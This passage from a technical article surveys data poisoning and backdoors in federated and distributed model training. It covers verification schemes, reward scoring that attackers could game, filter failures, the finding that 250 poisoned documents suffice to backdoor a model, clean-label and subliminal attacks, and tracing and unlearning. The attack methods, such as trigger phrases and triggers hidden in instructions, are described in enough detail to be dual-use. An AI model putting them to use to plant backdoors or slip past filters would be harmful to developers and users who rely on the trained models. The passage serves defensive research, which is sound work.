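An organiser can repeat the calculation behind a contribution instead of judging whether the result looks normal. Repeating every calculation would halve the amount of useful training, so organisers may prefer to check a random sample. If they check one contribution in 20, an attacker who needs only one false contribution has a 95% chance of avoiding a check, while one who cheats 20 times has a 36% chance of avoiding them all.

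Deposits can make cheating unprofitable. If each false contribution saves a participant $1 in computing costs and has a 5% chance of being detected, cheating would lose money on average when the participant forfeits a deposit of more than $19 if caught. This should deter someone who cheats for money, but a saboteur may accept the loss. Dolatabadi and colleagues reject random sampling for pipelines because some attacks can damage a model within a few steps.

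Repeating a calculation can also give a slightly different result, even when everyone is honest, because computers round numbers and different GPUs may add them in a different order. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. These small differences can grow over a long calculation.

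Verde, a system that Arasu Arun and colleagues described in 2025, fixes the order of operations so that honest machines get identical results. Several participants do the same job. If their results differ, a referee searches for the first operation on which they disagree and repeats only that operation. Searching a million steps takes about 20 comparisons, since each comparison halves the range. The method identifies the correct result if at least one participant is honest.

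TOPLOC, which researchers at Prime Intellect introduced in 2025, checks model-generated answers and allows for small rounding differences. The participant sends each answer with a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values. A checker runs the finished answer through the same model and compares the fingerprints. This is faster than generating the answer again because the model can process all the tokens at once. A mismatch can show that the participant used a smaller model or changed the prompt.

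Somebody could write an answer by hand and run it through the correct model to get a valid fingerprint. The checker therefore also needs evidence that the model would have generated those words, such as the result of the token-likelihood test.

Repeating the calculations exactly can close this gap in shared reinforcement learning. Blagoev and colleagues point out that if everyone uses the same model, reproducible calculations and a known random seed, a checker can regenerate an answer and reject any altered version. The organiser would have to choose the seed, because a participant could otherwise try many seeds and submit the longest answer, which would still pass the check.

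Repeating the computation could also expose a participant who secretly changed its stage of a pipeline, if the checker had the inputs and the earlier parameters. But it would not detect poisoned examples in the public training data, because an honest participant and an honest checker would both train on them and get the same result. Attested hardware would not detect them either. Repetition can also be too strict, because it would reject a participant who improved the model by using more data than the instructions required.

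### Pay by measured improvement

Gauntlet, the system behind the Covenant run, gives participants that freedom. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe how a computer called a validator measures the effect of each update:

score = loss before the update − loss after a small step in its direction

If the loss on a sample of text is 3.000 before the update and 2.998 afterwards, the score is 0.002. These scores vary a lot from round to round. The validator therefore ranks the participants it tests and combines the rankings over time, which reduces the effect of one lucky score on a participant's pay.

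A participant could still copy somebody else's update, since everyone can download the updates. Gauntlet therefore assigns each participant some text to train on, and the validator checks whether the update improves the model more on that text than on other text. Someone who did the training should usually pass, while a copier should pass only about half the time. The validator counts a pass as +1 and a failure as −1, keeps a running average, and multiplies the participant's rating by it to get the final score. A copier's average tends towards zero, and so does their final score.

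Pay is proportional to the square of how far a participant's score is above the lowest score. A participant 4 points above the lowest gets a share proportional to 16. If it splits its hardware between two accounts that are each 2 points above, their combined share is proportional to only 8. This discourages people from registering many weak accounts, but two accounts that submitted the same strong update undetected would earn more than one. The assigned text is meant to prevent that.

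In its first live run, Gauntlet trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters for 20,000 rounds. The model scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, the same as a conventionally trained comparison model. Its loss fell faster than the comparison model's during the first half of training. According to the 2025 paper, this may be because participants processed extra data or adjusted their settings to earn more. The comparison isn't exact, because nobody knows how much data they used.

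Each round of that run took the 15 highest-ranked participants' updates, rescaled them to the same length and combined them with equal weight. The Covenant run used the median length as a guide and accepted at most 20 updates per round. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates and 16.9 had theirs included. The difference does not measure how many were dishonest, because the system deliberately kept some participants in reserve.

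In the 2025 paper's simulations, the ratings favoured a participant who trained on twice as much data and penalised one whose model had fallen behind. This is useful evidence that the ratings can detect ordinary differences in effort and faults, but weak evidence that they would catch a skilled attacker. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that malicious behaviour can escape the scoring system and that a bad update may enter the model before its sender's rating falls.

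A backdoor is particularly hard to detect this way. If a participant trains properly on its assigned text and adds a few examples with a rare trigger, its update can still reduce the loss on both of the validator's samples. The participant would then be paid for an update that also planted a backdoor. The Covenant model's benchmark scores don't rule out such a backdoor.

Gauntlet also requires participants to trust one validator to score their work honestly, even though anyone can join the run. Bittensor allows several validators and requires them to put money at risk, but in the 2025 version the one with the largest stake chose which updates to include and supplied the reference copy of the model. Lidin and colleagues say that later versions could divide these tasks among validators.

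## Would central inspection have caught it?

Federated training hides each client's examples from everyone else, and many of the failures described so far seem to follow from that. If one trusted organisation instead collected all the data, read some of it and trained the model itself, it would easily catch some of these faults but would probably still miss others.

| Fault | What a central reader would see | What a federated server sees | Would reading catch it? |
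|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong format | −99 in a column of body weights | An unusual update, or nothing odd | Usually |
| Wrong labels | A scan next to the wrong diagnosis | An update that could come from unusual patients | Often, if the reader knows the subject |
| Openly harmful text | Instructions for making a bomb | An update much like those from harmless text | Almost always |
| Backdoor on rare inputs | A Southwest Airlines plane with the label "truck", if the reader happens to open that picture | An update of normal length, and good average accuracy | Only with a targeted search or a lot of luck |
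| Correctly labelled poison | Ordinary-looking examples with the right labels | An ordinary-looking update | Seldom |
| Altered update | Nothing, because the organisation computes every update | A very long update, or one that resembles the others | The fault can't occur |

The last column is partly a judgement, since few experiments have tested human readers.

With central training, nobody outside the organisation sends updates, so an outside attacker can only supply examples. The attacker can't multiply an update by 100, predict the next model to earn credit without training, or add noise that cancels in the sum. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that false examples can sometimes do as much harm as false updates, but the examples stay in the collection, where somebody may find them later. The protection against altered updates comes from the organisation doing the training itself, so it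 would hold even if nobody inspected the data. It requires honest staff, because an employee who controls the training program could change the model directly.

### Where reading helps

Common faults are easy to find. If a hospital has entered −99 for a fifth of its patients' weights, someone who reads 20 random records has a 99% chance of seeing the error at least once. In a federation, synthetic examples can partly replace this check, but they missed a bug that affected 1% of sentences.

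Harmful text is easy to find when there is a lot of it. In the main attack by Ye and colleagues on a federated chatbot, 1,500 of the 5,000 training examples were harmful, so a random sample of ten would have had a 97% chance of including at least one.

Wrong labels take more expertise to spot. A radiologist might notice that a scan doesn't match its diagnosis, while an engineer probably wouldn't. But an engineer with every hospital's records can compare them. If one hospital enters a disease under a code that the others use for something else, the mismatch should show up in a table of codes against test results.

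The organisation can also check facts that a federated server must accept from its clients. It counts the examples itself, so a client with 100 can't claim 900. It can find a patient who appears in two hospitals' files and remove the duplicate record. If it records where each example came from, it can later remove everything from a source that turns out to be bad.

Honest clients with unusual data may benefit most from central inspection. A server that has only the updates can't always distinguish a rare-disease clinic from an attacker, but a doctor who reads the clinic's records could usually tell whether they describe plausible patients. An attacker might forge convincing records, but that takes more work than making up an update.

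### Filters that can read the data

Large datasets have too many examples for people to read, so organisations mostly filter them with programs. How well these programs work depends heavily on the type of poison.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested two filters on a dataset with a conspicuous trigger, the word "BadMagick". One filter looked for words that were unusually common compared with an ordinary dataset, and the other asked a language model to judge the examples. Both found all the poisoned examples. The first had no false alarms. The second also flagged 6% of the other examples, but these were objectionable for different reasons.

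*TraceGuard* (2026) reports similar success with pictures and captions. In a test, removing the poisoned examples that the filter had detected, while keeping every clean example, cut the success rate of two attacks to 0.17%.

Filters did much worse in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), which hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones in a mathematics dataset. The paper tested three programs that look for unusual text and a language model that rated quality. Most versions found no poison at all. The best had an F1 score of 0.378 and still missed most of it. (F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are really poisoned with the share of the poison found, and a perfect filter scores 1.)

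Filters can also pass material that a person would reject. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied Poison Fountain, a service that sends deliberately faulty text and code to programs that collect training data from the web. Three researchers checked 322 of its documents by hand and found invented facts, misused software functions or broken logic in 68% of them. The researchers agreed closely with one another (kappa 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Six language models that applied the same criteria agreed much less with the human verdicts, with kappas of 0.16 to 0.57.

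The researchers then ran the code through the filters used to prepare the training data for StarCoder2, a family of language models that write code. The filters accepted 93.6% of the poisoned code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Filtering lowered the share of poisoned code documents that were faulty from 66.5% to 65.2%. The filters checked whether the documents looked like proper code, but not whether the code was correct.

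For text, three sets of filters kept 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of Poison Fountain's output. Much of the poison imitates technical documentation, and the same filters kept 0.2%, 0.3% and 55.3% of real technical documentation. They removed the poison mostly because of its format, which makes the low figures less reassuring.

This looks like the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, though Zhang and colleagues don't mention the law. Well-formed text is usually better than garbled text, so form is a reasonable proxy for quality, but it fails when someone deliberately writes well-formed nonsense. A central organisation that filters by form therefore has much the same problem as a server that filters by distance. The organisation can at least read a suspicious document, which the server can't do with a suspicious hospital's files.

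### 250 documents among millions

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of poisoning during pretraining, when a language model learns from a very large collection of text. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attacker needs to control a certain share of the training data or only a certain number of documents. Larger models usually train on more text, so if the share mattered, an attacker would need far more documents to poison a large model than a small one.

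They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, or about 260 billion tokens for the largest, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. For each combination of size and data, they trained separate models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents inserted at random points. They ran each setup three times, for 72 models in all.

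A poisoned document began like an ordinary one, then contained a trigger phrase followed by several hundred random tokens. The model was supposed to learn to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Within this range, adding clean text did not weaken the attack.

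Random spot checks would almost never find one of these documents, although anyone who opened one would see the gibberish immediately. If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest collection would hold about 155 million documents, one in every 620,000 of them poisoned. A reader who opened 10,000 at random would have a 1.6% chance of finding at least one poisoned document. To have an even chance, the reader would need to open about 430,000, which would take roughly four years of full-time work at one minute each.

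A program could do better in this case. Random tokens are very hard to predict, so a perplexity filter would probably flag most of these documents, although Zhang and colleagues note that published filtering systems don't include one. Such a filter would be less useful against a backdoor written in normal sentences.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other backdoors. One made a model switch from English to German. Another made a chat model answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. That backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, whether the researchers mixed them with 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

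The study doesn't show that 250 documents would compromise a finished chatbot. The researchers did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training. In the language-switching test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The researchers also tested only simple behaviours and models far smaller than today's largest. The 250-document figure also doesn't apply directly to a federation, where averaging reduces the effect of each client's training.

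An attacker also has to get the documents into the collection. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes these collections as "beyond what humans can scrutinize" and estimates how often text posted in web comments would end up in one. It found comments on 3.4% of sampled web pages. In simulations, 71.9% of false comments survived the conversion of those pages to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters. Multiplying the three gives about 0.13%. Removing duplicates made no difference.

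At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting, but they posted nothing on real sites, so the estimate doesn't account for moderators deleting spam. They also trained models on comments that favoured one company over a competitor. Instruction tuning removed more of the bias from larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

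Some deliberately useless text has already reached public collections. Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from Poison Fountain and two similar tools in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. They searched 443 million documents in FineWeb, a filtered collection built from that archive, and found one such document. They did not train a model on this material, so its effect is unknown.

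### Poison with the right labels

In a clean-label attack, every label is correct, and the attacker changes something else about the examples. *SAGE* (2026) points out that such attacks survive inspections that would immediately reveal a flipped label. For example, an attacker might slightly alter pictures of dogs and leave them labelled "dog". The pictures still look like dogs, but training on them causes the model to misclassify a particular picture of something else.

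According to *HalluProbe* (2026), backdoors with correct labels are harder to notice but generally weaker than those with false ones. One exception is ProAttack, described in Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples*, which hides the trigger in the instruction that accompanies each example. A model that sorts film reviews might see one wording of the instruction only with positive reviews and another wording with all the rest. It then learns to answer "positive" whenever it sees the first wording, even though every label in the training data is correct and every sentence reads naturally.

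ProAttack succeeded nearly 100% of the time on several text-classification tasks, in some cases with only six poisoned examples. None of four established defences stopped it on every dataset. An inspector who tabulated instructions against labels might spot the pattern if there were enough poisoned examples, but six could easily look like a coincidence.

The ProAttack paper recommends low-rank adapters as a defence because they limit how much the model can change. Federations often use such adapters anyway, but the adapters are unlikely to be enough protection, since the "BadMagic" backdoor that Biswas and colleagues tested spread between clients through them.

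### Traits hidden in ordinary data

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes how Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They gave a teacher model a preference for a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any explicit reference to the animal, then trained a student model on the numbers. The student then preferred the same animal.

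Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the models' common starting point. If the student starts with the same parameters the teacher once had, any training that makes its output more like the teacher's also tends to move its parameters towards the teacher's, so the student picks up the preference too. Training doesn't tend to move a student that starts from different parameters in that direction, and in their tests the preference did not pass between such models.

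Researchers disagree about whether a common starting point is necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animal preferences in both directions between the model families OLMo and Qwen and concluded that none had passed across. But Tang and colleagues did find some transfer between different models. They counted how many students preferred the animal more strongly than every student in a comparison group that had trained on numbers from an unbiased model:

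| Teacher and student | Students above the whole comparison group | Typical gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gain is the percentage-point increase in the probability of naming the animal. Teacher and student therefore don't have to share a starting point, but the effect is usually small unless they are the same model. Most of these models had only 160 million parameters, which may explain some of the disagreement with earlier work.

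A person reading the numbers would see nothing wrong, but statistics might reveal more. In the smaller models, artificial sequences that copied only how often the teacher used each number kept 40% to 92% of the effect, so comparing those frequencies with an unbiased model's might show a difference. In four larger models, such sequences kept only 5% to 36%.

Draganov and colleagues extended the idea to ordinary instructions and answers, and their version also works between different models. The answers are short and look harmless, but they come from a model that favours a particular person, country or religion. The kinds of filter that had found every "BadMagick" example found less than 6% of this poison, even when the language model acting as judge was given the target and an exact description of the attack. They flagged clean data about as often.

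Removing the flagged examples made little difference. GPT-4.1 trained on the rest of the pro-Reagan version named Ronald Reagan as its favourite in 64% of answers, compared with 80% when the researchers removed a random tenth of the examples instead. Having another model rewrite every training answer reduced the figure only to 60%.

The judge failed partly because the researchers had already used the same language model to filter the poison, removing every example in which it noticed the bias. A different judge or human readers might find more. The researchers thought the examples looked harmless, but they did not formally test human readers.

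Questioning the finished model directly worked better. A judge reported a problem in every test of the ordinary attack, compared with 30% of tests on a clean model. The questions worked much less well when the bias appeared only after a trigger. A federated server could run the same tests, because it has the finished model.

### What inspection costs the attacker

Inspection can be useful even if it never finds any poison, because the threat of it forces attackers to disguise their data. In a federation, nobody else reads a client's data, so a malicious client doesn't need correct labels or subliminal signals to disguise its poison. It can train directly on bomb recipes and pictures of planes labelled as trucks.

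The evidence suggests that hiding poison can require much more of it. In the tests by Draganov and colleagues, success depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number, and most of the datasets consisted entirely of poison. An attacker who could supply only 250 of 155 million documents would probably achieve nothing this way, although 250 were enough for the crude gibberish attack. The comparison is loose because Draganov and colleagues studied fine-tuning and a general bias, while the gibberish study looked mainly at pretraining and a trigger.

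But clean data doesn't always weaken subtle poison. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) started with 600 poisoned examples, based on archaic names for birds, that could make a model adopt a certain persona when the name Michael appeared. With up to 1,000 clean examples of the same kind added, the persona appeared at most 8.3% of the time. With 20,000, it appeared 71.9% of the time in one model and 77.3% in another. The models with more clean data also trained for more steps, which may explain part of the increase. Adding general instructions instead of similar examples almost never had this effect.

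### Tracing a failure to its source

Once a model has failed, an organisation with all the data can look for the examples responsible. *Delta-Influence* (2024) does this with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular prediction. If a photo app labels a plane as a truck, an engineer can open the most influential examples, remove the false ones and retrain the model.

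The engineer has to find nearly all of the poisoned documents. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining fails if unidentified poison remains, because the new model learns the backdoor again. If somebody had planted 500 documents in the gibberish experiment and the engineer had found half, the other 250 would still have been enough to create the backdoor.

Retraining a large model is also expensive, so researchers have developed machine unlearning, which tries to remove the effect of certain examples from a finished model. Schoepf and Foster's method needs only some of the poisoned examples, and it lowered accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method. Results are less consistent across methods. *MUBox* (2025) found that success varied considerably with the attack and the setting, even assuming that the model's owner had already identified the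 poison.

A federated server can't open the examples, but it can try to trace a failure to a client. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, propose a method called FLForensics. During training, the server stores the shared model and the clients' updates from selected rounds. If somebody later reports that the model labels a green car as a bird, the server gives each client a score:

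score = −Σ learning rate × (gradient of the loss for "bird" on the green car) · (client's update)

The sum covers the stored rounds in which the client took part, and the dot stands for multiplying matching parameters and adding the results. A positive score means the client's updates made the wrong answer more likely.

An honest client with many pictures of birds might also get a high score, because its updates make "bird" more likely in general. The server therefore calculates a second score for the same label on a random input. Suppose the attacker scores 0.5 for the green car and 0.1 for the random input, while the honest client scores 0.5 and 0.6. The attacker's updates make "bird" more likely for the car in particular, and the server looks for groups of clients with this pattern.

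Jia and colleagues report that FLForensics traced malicious clients accurately on five datasets, even when attackers adapted to it. Methods designed for central training did less well when the researchers applied them to federated learning. FLForensics also covers clients that follow the training procedure but train on false data. Checks for inconsistent updates can miss these clients.

It can't work with ordinary secure aggregation, because the server needs each client's update. Storage may also be a problem. For a model with a billion parameters at two bytes each, updates from 50 clients over 100 rounds would take 10 terabytes. Somebody also has to notice the failure first, which may take a long time if the backdoor affects only rare inputs.

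Tracing an error also gives a less specific result than in central training. If the server traces a wrong diagnosis to one hospital, it can't identify which records caused it. The hospital can search its own files and correct them, but if it is dishonest, it can say it found nothing.

### Removing a client's influence

The server can then remove the client's whole contribution, including whatever the model learned from its good data. The most reliable way to do this is to train again without that client. A group of hospitals could do so if the other hospitals still had their data and were willing to repeat the work. A keyboard company probably couldn't, because many of the phones that took part will have deleted their data or gone out of use.

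Federated unlearning tries to avoid retraining by working from stored updates. *PrivEraserVerify* (Goswami, 2026) reports a method that is up to two or three times as fast as retraining. Shaaban and colleagues also found that unlearning took far fewer resources than retraining, but a partial repair may leave some of the damage. *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) warns that the updates, which the server again has to use as a proxy, may not fully reflect the effect of the deleted data, so the model may not forget it completely.

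Somebody also has to check that the unlearning worked. Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning*, argue that verification should be a standard part of the process, especially in fields such as healthcare. If a backdoor's trigger is known, the server can test whether it still works. Otherwise, a good test score after unlearning is still little evidence that the backdoor is gone.

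### A comparison that is still missing

The best test of how much inspection helps would be to pool a poisoned dataset and filter it before training one model, then divide the same dataset among clients and train another with a robust aggregation rule. A literature search found no such experiment, but may have missed one.

The closest evidence comes from *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025), which used RandEigen, a robust rule designed for federations, in central training on handwritten digits. RandEigen cut the success rate of two data-poisoning attacks from more than 85% to less than 5%, while accuracy fell by less than 1.5%. One was gradient matching, a clean-label attack that someone inspecting the data would have little chance of noticing. For this kind of poison, examining how examples change the model may be more useful than inspecting the examples themselves.

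The experiment doesn't show whether a federation would have done equally well. The paper's federated tests used different attacks, in which malicious clients controlled their updates, and it didn't compare RandEigen with a filter that reads the data. In central training, the rule also had an advantage that no federated server has, because the trainer computed every gradient itself and so knew that each one came from the data.
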